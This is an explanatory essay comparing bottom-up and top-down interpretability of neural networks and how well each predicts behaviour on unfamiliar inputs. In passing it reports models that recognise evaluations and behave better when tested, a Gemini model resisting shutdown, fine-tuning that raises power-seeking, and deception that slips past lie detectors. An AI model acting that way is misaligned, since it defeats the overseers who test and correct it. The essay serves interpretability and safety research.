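# Bottom-up and top-down explanations of neural networks, and how well they predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

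## The two approaches and what it means to predict unfamiliar behaviour

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It performs many simple arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers in those steps, called *weights*, until the outputs match the examples. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights, trained mainly to continue text. Their developers can inspect every weight and still not know why a model gives a particular answer. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens between input and output.

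A *bottom-up explanation* of a neural network starts from the network's parts and works up to its behaviour. A *top-down explanation* starts from a behaviour, a concept or a candidate algorithm and looks for what corresponds to it inside the network. Either kind can fit everything a network has done so far. Predicting what the network will do on inputs unlike those it learned from is much harder, and those inputs are also the most likely to reveal that an explanation is wrong.

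### Looking inside a language model

Suppose a language model receives the text "The Colosseum is in the city of" and continues with "Rome". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites them. The intermediate numbers are called *activations*, and they depend on the input, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. A neuron is a single entry in such a list.

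An *attention head* is a component that moves information between positions in the text. The model produces the next word at the end of the sentence, so some head has to carry information about the Colosseum forward to that point. A head's attention pattern is how strongly it draws on each earlier position, which researchers can plot and read.

A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents a property of the input, such as "landmark in Italy". A single neuron often responds to more than one feature. For example, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. A common explanation is that a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each property with a combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap.

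A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this packing. It might represent a list of 1,000 activations using only a few entries from a dictionary of 16,000, then rebuild the list from those few. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and activity in the dictionary. With luck, one entry switches on for Italian landmarks and little else, and a researcher can label it by reading the texts that activate it.

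A *probe* is simpler. The researcher collects activations from sentences about Italian landmarks and French ones, then fits a basic classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it, a limitation that Bereska and Gavves stress. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recounts similar doubts among neuroscientists about whether information that can be decoded from a group of neurons plays any role in what the brain does.

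To learn what the model uses, researchers change its internal state and check whether the output changes. *Ablation* removes or neutralises a part, such as by replacing a head's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. If the model then stops answering "Rome", the head contributed to that answer. An *interchange intervention* copies part of the internal state from one run into another. For example, a researcher saves the activations from the Colosseum sentence, then runs "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which normally yields "Paris", with one piece of the state replaced by its counterpart from the Colosseum run. If the answer changes to "Rome", that piece carries the location.

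Copying Colosseum activations into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether a piece of the model is enough to produce "Rome", and copying the other way tests whether the model needs that piece. If two heads each carry the location, the model needs only one of them, so a researcher who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Here it might include neurons that respond to the word "Colosseum", a head that carries the location forward, and later neurons that turn it into "Rome". *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of this for circuits, called the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives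 a different output from the full model. The error depends on the set of inputs tested, so a circuit with zero error on sentences about landmarks may have a large error on other inputs.

### Where an explanation starts, what level it is stated at, and how anyone tests it

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer networks from their neurons, features and connections, which Bereska and Gavves call a bottom-up approach. An early success was the discovery of curve detectors, units in image networks that respond to curved lines. Researchers have since found them in many vision models. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) call their approach in *Representation Engineering* "top-down". One of their main examples is honesty. They give a model tasks that call for honest answers and matching tasks that do not, record the activations in both conditions, and fit a linear model to find the direction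 along which the activations differ. They can then monitor or push the model along that direction without knowing which heads or neurons produce it. Researchers disagree about which approach deserves more of the field's effort.

The terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" combine three things that can vary independently: where an inquiry starts, the level at which the explanation is stated, and how researchers test it.

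The usual vocabulary for levels of analysis comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three in 1982. For a cash register, the *computational* level covers what problem the machine solves, which is addition. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recalls Marr's point that shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the cashier rings up the items in, and addition has that property. The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The *implementational* level covers the gears or the chip. Different algorithms can perform the same addition, and different hardware can run the same algorithm.

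Explanations at the computational level can give specific predictions even if no one has examined the model's internals. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so we would expect them to do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where how common it is should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report a test of this on GPT-4. When the model counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, which is presumably less common in ordinary text.

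An explanation at the implementational level can be perfectly accurate and still useless. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has such an explanation, the complete record of its arithmetic on a given input. This record amounts to a proof that the input yields the output, but it is far too long to help anyone understand the network, and it covers only that input.

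Two compatible findings can seem to contradict each other when they describe networks at different levels of abstraction. Researchers had disagreed about whether networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, all reach the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the circuits differ, but that a single more abstract algorithm describes them all.

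An explanation's level of abstraction is also separate from its starting point. Zou and colleagues give each approach its own algorithmic and implementational level. For mechanistic interpretability, the algorithmic level consists of node-to-node connections, and the implementational level consists of the neurons and circuits that realise them. For representation engineering, the algorithmic level consists of representational spaces, and the implementational level consists of the activity of whole populations of neurons. So a bottom-up project can end in a short statement of an algorithm, and a top-down explanation need not be abstract.

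Most interpretability work tests an explanation by intervening on the model. For example, if an attention head carries the location, overwriting it should change the answer. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers rarely test explanations by predicting the model's outputs on inputs it has not yet received. The two tests can give conflicting results. Li and colleagues found attention patterns that predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablation showed that some of the heads producing those patterns work against that rule.

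Circuit discovery is hard to label as bottom-up or top-down. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as completing "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", then ablates or patches components one at a time, keeps those that matter, and works out what each one does. Starting from a behaviour sounds top-down, but the resulting explanation is about heads and connections, and researchers classify it as bottom-up.

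Méloux and colleagues divide the approaches more cleanly. They call circuit discovery "where-then-what" because it first locates the responsible parts and then interprets them. The alternative, "what-then-where", first proposes an algorithm and then searches the activations for a place where the network might carry it out. Both strategies start from a fixed behaviour. On that view, circuit discovery is top-down in its choice of question and bottom-up in how it finds the answer. Calling it bottom-up is reasonable, but the researcher selected the parts because they mattered on sentences like the one about Mary and John, which doesn't guarantee that they matter on other sentences.

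### Distribution shift and a classifier of numbers

Inputs are *in-distribution* when they resemble the ones researchers used to train the model or build the explanation. They are *out-of-distribution* when they differ in some stated way, and the change from one to the other is a *distribution shift*. The standard mathematical guarantees about learning assume that no shift occurs, so they don't apply when one does.

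In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, for example, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ask a language model whether a price falls within a given range. The familiar version uses dollars. An unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign, which leaves the comparison of numbers unchanged. The researchers chose changes of this kind that lowered the model's accuracy in practice.

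The training text of large language models is so vast that nobody can be certain it contained no prices in lira. Huang and colleagues therefore treat wording and values that are frequent in such text as in-distribution. It also helps to distinguish the data that trained the model from the data that shaped the explanation, since a model may have seen many lira prices that the researcher who explained it never considered.

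A toy example shows why examining a network's internals might help. Suppose a developer wants a classifier to identify even numbers, and trains it on numbers that end in 0, labelled "yes", and odd numbers, labelled "no". The rule "ends in 0" fits the training data as well as "is even" does.

| Number | Like the training data? | Output under "is even" | Output under "ends in 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
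| 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| 250 | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | yes | no | no |
| 133 | yes | no | no |
| 14 | no | yes | no |

Testing the classifier on numbers that resemble the training data cannot distinguish the two rules, and more than two rules fit that data. Among rules that depend only on the last digit, the examples determine the answer for 0 and the five odd digits, but not for 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each of those four digits could have either answer, so 16 such rules score perfectly on the training data. The rule the classifier has learned is its *generalisation rule*.

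The internal evidence could be the way a model represents numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that language models do this partly through waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. Other networks need not do the same. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that, in models trained on addition from scratch, whether such waves emerge depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. For a number *a*, the wave of period 2 includes the term cos(2π*a*/2), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. The wave of period 10 includes cos(2π*a*/10), which is 1 for numbers that end in 0 and at most 0.81 for odd numbers.

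A classifier that takes these waves as input can fit its training data with either of two rules. It can output "yes" whenever the period-2 term is positive, or whenever the period-10 term exceeds 0.9. Both rules output "yes" on 30, where both terms are 1, and "no" on 7, where neither term is high enough. On 14 the period-2 term is 1 and the period-10 term is −0.81, so the first rule outputs "yes" and the second outputs "no".

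A researcher needs only the inputs 30 and 7 to find out which classifier this is. An interchange intervention copies the period-2 wave from the run on 7 into the run on 30. If the answer flips to "no", the classifier depends on evenness, and the forecast for 14 is "yes". If the answer stays the same but copying the period-10 wave flips it, the forecast for 14 is "no".

Looking inside a network helps only when the competing rules leave different traces there on familiar inputs. Suppose the researcher had only noticed a neuron that is active on 10, 30 and 250 and silent on 7 and 133. "Even" and "ends in 0" describe that neuron equally well, so the explanation would be as ambiguous as the data. A probe for evenness would also fail, since both classifiers contain the period-2 wave whether or not they use it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes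 the same point with a model that translates English into Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article "el" could stand for "doctor" or for "male".

The intervention also has a weakness, because it creates a state that no real number produces, in which the number ends in 0 and is odd. Bereska and Gavves warn that if an intervention breaks a behaviour only by pushing the model outside its normal range, we learn little about the circuit.

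Li and colleagues built a real counterpart to the number classifier, using strings of brackets. Their training data fit two rules, "as many opening as closing brackets" and "every bracket properly nested". A string such as ")(" satisfies the first rule but breaks the second. All 270 of their models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but they diverged on strings where the two rules give different answers. A small group followed neither rule on those strings and instead judged them by their first symbol, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. Such a rule is the hardest case for this line of work, because the model does not use it on any input the researcher has run.

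Anyone could find out what the classifier does with 14 by running it, but this is often not possible for real systems. Huang and colleagues note that the inputs to a language model combine in too many ways for testing to cover them. A tester also has to think of trying 14. Some situations are hard to recreate in a test. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) mentions the possibility of a deceptive model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

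### What researchers try to predict, and what a prediction has to beat

In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a model's output. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the scientific sense, a testable expectation about what will happen under stated conditions. To test an explanation of a model, researchers need predictions about the model in this scientific sense.

A prediction based on a model's internals needs a *behaviour-only baseline*, a forecast made without access to them. If a tool that reads activations correctly forecasts 80% of a model's answers, the figure means little until we know how well a person could do by watching a few answers or asking the model to explain itself. The information that seems to come from the internals may also be available from behaviour, a problem that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call the "elicitation confounder" in *Pando*.

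There is a limit to how much an interpretability tool can improve predictions of a model's behaviour. Let *D* be a record of the model's answers to some questions, *V* the model's own explanation of them, *W* the tool's output, and *Y* the model's answer to a new input *X*. Adding *W* can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)). Here *I* is conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X* can learn about *Y* from *W*. If they can learn nothing more, the gain is zero, however accurate the tool seems by itself.

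The fair baseline depends on what is being forecast. When that is the *rule a model follows*, as with the brackets, the baseline is a forecast from the training settings, which can reveal a lot about the rule. None of the one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained learned the nesting rule, so anyone who knew the number of layers could already get many cases right. Li and colleagues report that forecasts based on attention patterns improved on this kind of baseline.

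Another target is *whether an answer will be correct*. The obvious comparison is with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the words of its own answer, which Huang and colleagues use as one of their baselines. Confidence tends to be a decent guide on familiar inputs, so a method that reads the model's internals has to predict better than confidence does on unfamiliar inputs, where confidence may no longer track accuracy.

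Researchers can also try to predict *which specially constructed input will fool a model*. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, counts characters to determine where to break lines in fixed-width text. It also describes "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the count. But people without access to a model's internals can also fool it, by guesswork or automated search. An illusion is good evidence for the explanation to the extent that arbitrary sequences, inserted in the same places, leave the count unchanged.

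Zhong and colleagues set a broader target, *a model's decisions on inputs the forecaster has not seen*. Every forecaster gets the same ten examples of the model's decisions, and some also get the output of one interpretability tool on those ten. Keeping the number of examples fixed matters because extra examples would improve anyone's forecast. The remaining inputs come from the same pool as the ten, so the forecaster hasn't seen them, but they aren't unusual inputs for the model. This is therefore a milder test than the lira sign or the number 14.

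The last target is *how fine-tuning spreads to other behaviour*. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and it often changes behaviour that those examples don't cover. For instance, Hunter and colleagues found that a model trained to claim that it is sentient often becomes more power-seeking. The forecast has to be made before the fine-tuned model exists, so the model itself is unfamiliar.

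Outsiders can guess at the result in several ways. They can instruct the original model to act out the trait and see what else changes, look at what the same training did to other models, or ask a language model to predict the result. They can also ignore the trait and assume that fine-tuning moves a model in much the same direction whatever the examples contain, a tendency that Hunter and colleagues call drift. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested a forecaster that receives the name of a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of failure, and estimates the probability that training on the dataset will make the failure more common. The forecaster did well above chance without access to the model itself.

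## The arguments for starting from parts and for starting from behaviour

Both sides use unfamiliar inputs to argue for their approach. Researchers who favour starting from parts think that predicting what a network will do in an untested situation requires knowing its mechanism. Researchers who favour starting from behaviour doubt that anyone will have that knowledge in a usable form, and point out that most forecasts about weather or living things rely on coarser descriptions.

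### The case for starting from parts

The bottom-up argument has three premises:

1. A network uses the same weights on familiar and unfamiliar inputs.
2. An accurate account of what those weights compute therefore holds for every input, including inputs nobody has tried.
3. Researchers who start from concepts they chose in advance can find evidence for those concepts even when the network works differently.

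If all three are true, anyone who wants to forecast behaviour on unfamiliar inputs should study the parts and build up from there. Everyone agrees that the weights stay the same, but they disagree about whether anyone can get an accurate enough account and whether starting from parts avoids misleading concepts.

The worry about misleading concepts comes from experience. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) gives the example of an image model that contains a dog-head detector. The layer just before the detector has units for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that layer can identify dog heads accurately by combining these units, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer contains the dog-head detector. The mistake makes no difference on ordinary photographs, but if a picture had a snout, fur and eyes scattered around the frame, the probe could indicate a dog head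 even though the network's own detector did not activate.

Olah proposes instead to study small pieces of the network "without an a priori theory". If a circuit is small enough, a claim about what it does becomes a mathematical question, but such claims cover very little of what a model does. Olah doesn't want researchers to work at this level forever, but they could return to it to check higher-level claims. Mathematicians can do the same with axioms and programmers with assembly code, though they rarely work at those levels.

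A detailed theory can also show where a broad one breaks down. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to individual molecules, and it fails when the gas condenses into a liquid. Predicting that failure takes a more detailed theory. Olah sees a parallel in the training of language models, where error falls along a curve with a visible bump. The likely cause is *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the first time. Researchers had already published a curve with such a bump, though, so the detailed theory explained this exception but didn't predict it.

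The eventual aim is to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which must hold even in the worst case outside the training distribution. Nobody can check such a claim input by input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of just ten tokens. Olah hopes that researchers could instead enumerate a complete set of features, but calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

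Leo Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for trying to understand networks fully. He compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the results together can be misleading, whereas opening a debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Looking inside a network matters most when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is well-intentioned or that it is scheming. Gao also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of foreseeing when it will stop working.

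Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers needed a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how a small language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to few others. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Gao reports that half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as the one from 2022. Each head in that earlier circuit had 64 channels.

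The newer circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. To check that a circuit can do a task on its own, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. If they average over sentences from the task, the replaced parts still carry information that all those sentences share, such as that a name comes next. Gao's team removed that information by averaging over the whole training distribution instead. But the circuits come from new models built to be readable, and Gao can only guess that the technique will extend to existing models.

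The main objection is that every usable account is incomplete, and an incomplete account isn't guaranteed to hold on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an explanation gives the wrong output on 1% of familiar inputs. If a shift makes exactly those inputs 50 times as common, the explanation will be wrong half the time. In general, an error rate of *ε* can grow to as much as *Kε* when no input becomes more than *K* times as likely. If the shift introduces new inputs, *K* is infinite and the original error rate doesn't limit how often the explanation is wrong on them.

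Gao accepts that full understanding is a long way off. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures, so researchers use weaker ones. A commenter on the essay argues that the goal is unattainable even for one question at a time, because being certain of an answer would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it. The same commenter doubts that looser arguments would do much better, because the rest of a network often compensates when a researcher disables one part, and some attention heads counteract behaviour that others produce. Another reader, a mathematician, asks whether there might be a good explanation for every small region of the input space but none for the whole. If so, a researcher would need to know which region an unfamiliar input belongs to before predicting the model's behaviour.

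Starting from parts doesn't free researchers from assumptions either. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, reply to Olah that someone has to decide which components to analyse, what to perturb and which behaviours to record. Many researchers assumed the meaningful units were neurons, then switched to directions in activation space when neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Gao and colleagues similarly say that the circuits found in earlier work may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose.

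A failed forecast would do little to refute the pure bottom-up argument, since its defenders can always say that the account was incomplete. A fairer test is whether forecasts improve as accounts get more complete. The argument would gain support if researchers who had studied a model's internals only on familiar inputs predicted a specific failure that people who knew only its behaviour missed. It would be weakened if using circuits with higher faithfulness scores did not help researchers forecast the model's answers after a shift in inputs.

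### The case for starting from behaviour

The top-down argument has two premises:

1. Large systems often have regularities that are simpler and more stable than the activity of their parts.
2. A coarse description of such a regularity can stay true under a shift that makes a detailed description wrong.

On this view, researchers should first find the level at which a system behaves regularly and then describe the system at that level. Zou and colleagues draw on the physicist P. W. Anderson's essay "More Is Different", which argues that complex phenomena need explanations at their own level. They also borrow a contrast between two views of the brain, one named after the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington and the other after the physicist John Hopfield.

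| | Mechanistic interpretability (bottom-up) | Representation engineering (top-down) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching view of the brain | Sherringtonian | Hopfieldian |
| Primary unit of analysis | Neurons and the connections between them | Representations spread across populations of neurons |
| Record in neuroscience, as Zou and colleagues see it | Explains simple mechanisms, struggles with complex phenomena | More promising for higher-level cognition |

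Zou and colleagues' most specific evidence is that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that a purely circuit-based account of these networks can't be right, even in principle. That seems too strong. If several layers can do the same job, a list of the parts that matter on one set of inputs will be incomplete, but a circuit-based account could still describe the redundant mechanism. The finding is a problem for ablation, because a part that seems idle on familiar inputs may take over on others.

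Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote that work, has since argued against mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) observe that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules. They note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation that fits in about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They also argue that the field has a poor record. In one case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In another, researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but these components did less well when the format of the task changed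 slightly.

Both examples show explanations failing after a shift, so they are directly relevant to prediction. But BERT's misleading pattern came from reading the sentences that most activated a neuron, a much weaker method than working through a circuit's arithmetic. Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compressing a model into an explanation loses the edge cases, where risks often arise. This is a good argument against short mechanistic explanations, but it applies just as well to a single direction for honesty, which compresses the model far more.

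A more general argument is that detailed prediction may require running the system. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, bases this on *computational irreducibility*. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without simulating every moment in between. An irreducible system has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its future state is to run it through every step. Ecologists have argued that many ecosystems are irreducible, and Park thinks advanced AI systems interacting with their surroundings probably will be too. Full access to the internals wouldn't help, because the obstacle is the number of steps.

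Coarse predictions can hold even when detailed ones fail. Ecologists may be unable to predict which species of tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, yet still predict the forest's overall composition fairly well. Park notes, however, that coarse models usually give only the direction of a change or the rough shape of a relationship. They rarely make precise predictions that succeed. One exception is the prediction from evolutionary theory that most sexually reproducing species will have about as many male as female offspring.

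Irreducibility hardly matters for predicting how a language model will answer one prompt, because anyone with access can run the model. It matters when testing is impractical or running the system would be dangerous. Even then, it limits how detailed a forecast can be, but not what the forecast can be based on. One reply to Park makes this point with the game-playing program AlphaZero. Nobody can predict its moves without running it. But if a researcher learned from its internals that it searches through possible moves and places a high value on winning positions, they could predict that it would play well. Park responded that he was somewhat more hopeful about extracting such coarse information.

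The top-down case is also weak because researchers fit their concepts to behaviour they have already observed. A direction that separates honest from dishonest answers in one set of tasks might track something that only correlated with honesty in those tasks. Vilas and colleagues give the example of a model that distinguishes cats and dogs from inanimate objects. It might have an abstract representation of animals, or it might rely on the backgrounds of the photographs. Its behaviour would look the same in either case until someone tested it on a photograph of a dog in an unusual place. The ideal gas law has a similar limitation, since none of its variables indicates when a gas will condense and the law will stop applying.

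A concept or candidate algorithm gains support if researchers fix it in advance and it still predicts a model's behaviour after they change the topic, wording and format, and does so better than a forecast from behaviour alone. If the predictions work only on inputs written from the original templates, the concept is narrower than its name suggests. The predictions also need to be specific enough to fail, unlike "the model will usually be honest", which would seem correct after almost any change to the inputs.

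### What neuroscience adds

Neuroscientists have argued since their field began about whether to start from the brain's parts or from behaviour. Some hoped that mapping the brain's connections in the finest detail would eventually explain cognition. Vilas and colleagues cite another researcher's verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered". They suggest this happened partly because circuits rarely correspond one-to-one with the steps of an algorithm, and partly because there are too many parts to study them all, so researchers relied on assumptions, often unstated, about which ones matter.

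A complete map of a system may still not be enough to explain it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard tools of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand perfectly. It ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all of its wiring and its 3,510 transistors, accurately enough to simulate it running real games. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

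In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong is not specialised for Donkey Kong. It carries out a simple function, such as addition, which different games use in different ways. Jonas and Kording warn that the finding is "unlikely to generalize to other games", which would be a failure of out-of-distribution prediction.

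The simulation, by contrast, can run other games. It shows that a complete account of the parts extends to new inputs, as the bottom-up argument claims, but it predicts by simulating the whole chip and doesn't explain how the chip works. A short explanation would mention registers, which store numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds them. Jonas and Kording couldn't recover that explanation from the wiring and recordings with the usual methods. They think disabling transistors would have revealed more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Circuit researchers do something similar when they study one narrow behaviour.

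The study shows the risk of inferring what a part does from what breaks without it. It is weaker evidence against explaining a system by its parts, since registers and arithmetic units are also parts, only larger. Engineers designed the chip around those units, but a trained network may not divide up so neatly.

Vilas and colleagues propose working at several levels at once, so that findings at each level narrow the options at the others. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in processing speech, but they understood what each region contributes only after they had hypothesised the computational steps. In a study of language models, researchers similarly located layers that seemed to carry factual information, but intervening there did not edit the facts as they expected. Vilas and colleagues suggest that mapping out the steps of recall first might have led to a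 better account of those layers. Conversely, knowing what a network's components can compute rules out some candidate algorithms.

They also want *severe tests*, which a proposed mechanism would very probably fail if it were wrong. A prediction should differ from what we would expect of an untrained network or a rival mechanism. Unfamiliar inputs can provide such a test if researchers choose ones for which the rival mechanisms predict different outputs, as the two rules for the number classifier did for 14. The proposal to combine levels would gain support if joint explanations passed such tests more often than one-directional explanations that took the same effort. If adding a hypothesised algorithm to a circuit rarely improved the forecast, the combination would be of little use for prediction.

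### The turn to measured tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a goal for future models. They then recommend trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't require looking inside the model.

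Nanda and colleagues' leading example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts, one about being in a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The original score was therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour in situations it didn't take for tests. The researchers showed this with a crude top-down intervention, without understanding the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction might itself have induced misalignment, but doubt that this explains the result.

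The team's experience with sparse autoencoders pushed it in the same direction. It spent much of 2024 on them, at first measuring how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features. It also predicted that a probe built on a few readable features would generalise better out of distribution than an ordinary probe, which proved mostly wrong. This is evidence against the hope that readable parts bring robustness, though a probe on learned features is far from a full account of a mechanism. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want. That suggests using bottom-up tools to find candidate concepts and top-down ones to test them.

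The first commenter on the essay objected that major discoveries rarely come from people who reason backwards from a goal, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin planning around the practical benefits of their theories. Nanda and colleagues had already conceded that undirected science might yield the most important insights. They said that some researchers should pursue it, but they think too many already do.

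In an essay published four days after theirs, Gao argued that ambitious work can also measure its progress, by how simple and faithful its circuits are. One of Gao's supporters added that pragmatic methods may achieve only limited results, because researchers find a warning signal and then optimise against it, which tends to hide whatever produces the signal. Even the reader who called full understanding unattainable wanted ambitious projects to continue, partly because they seem more likely to carry over to very different systems. So the two camps disagree mainly about how much of each kind of research there should be.

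Proxy tasks have an out-of-distribution problem too. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", so it could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The pragmatic approach therefore relies on the empirical assumption that the methods that do best on today's tasks will also do best on later models and different inputs. A stable ranking of methods would make deeper understanding somewhat less urgent, but if the ranking changed with every new model or dataset, progress on proxy tasks would be weak evidence of progress on the cases that matter.

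### How positions moved in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known group pursuing the bottom-up programme, moved towards the pragmatic side. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing a model's cognition at several levels of abstraction. The team also wants to forecast how training will shape a model's alignment.

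One of Lindsey's reasons, that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Simple methods worked in 2025, when the DeepMind team read a Gemini model's written reasoning, changed its instructions, and found out why it sometimes resisted shutdown. As written reasoning becomes less reliable, forecasts made from outside the model get weaker, and looking inside it can add more.

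Other researchers became more optimistic about starting from parts. In the 2026 conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits built from ordinary neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting their positive and negative activity separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. Better tools and different thresholds account for some of that gap, so it doesn't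 measure how much the networks themselves have changed.

If individual neurons are readable, researchers can study a network directly, without first training a second one that only approximates it. That would remove one source of error, but researchers could still misinterpret a neuron that seems readable. Cammarata describes one that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to respond to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who labelled it from the early examples would have wrongly predicted its response to the full phrase. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tests descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons fire. To support the bottom-up argument, such descriptions would also have to predict the model's answers on inputs unlike the ones used to write them.

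## Simplified models and circuits that match the original only on familiar inputs

A network's full arithmetic is too long to read, so researchers usually explain a reduced version of it, called a *simplified proxy*. They might keep only a few of the directions along which the network's activations vary, or a couple of dozen attention heads. The proxy still turns inputs into outputs, so researchers can run it alongside the original and count how often their outputs match. Where the outputs differ, an explanation of the proxy is probably wrong about the original.

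### A network that matches brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting at most 10 deep. After "( [ ]", the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". The researchers scored only the harder cases, in which the matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back.

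Each network had two layers with one attention head each, and seems to have learned a method similar to one that people had already written by hand. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is. The second attends to the most recent bracket at the current depth, which is the one to close.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head. At every position, such a head computes a *query* and a *key*, which here are lists of 32 numbers. The attention that position *i* pays to an earlier position *j* depends on how well *i*'s query lines up with *j*'s key:

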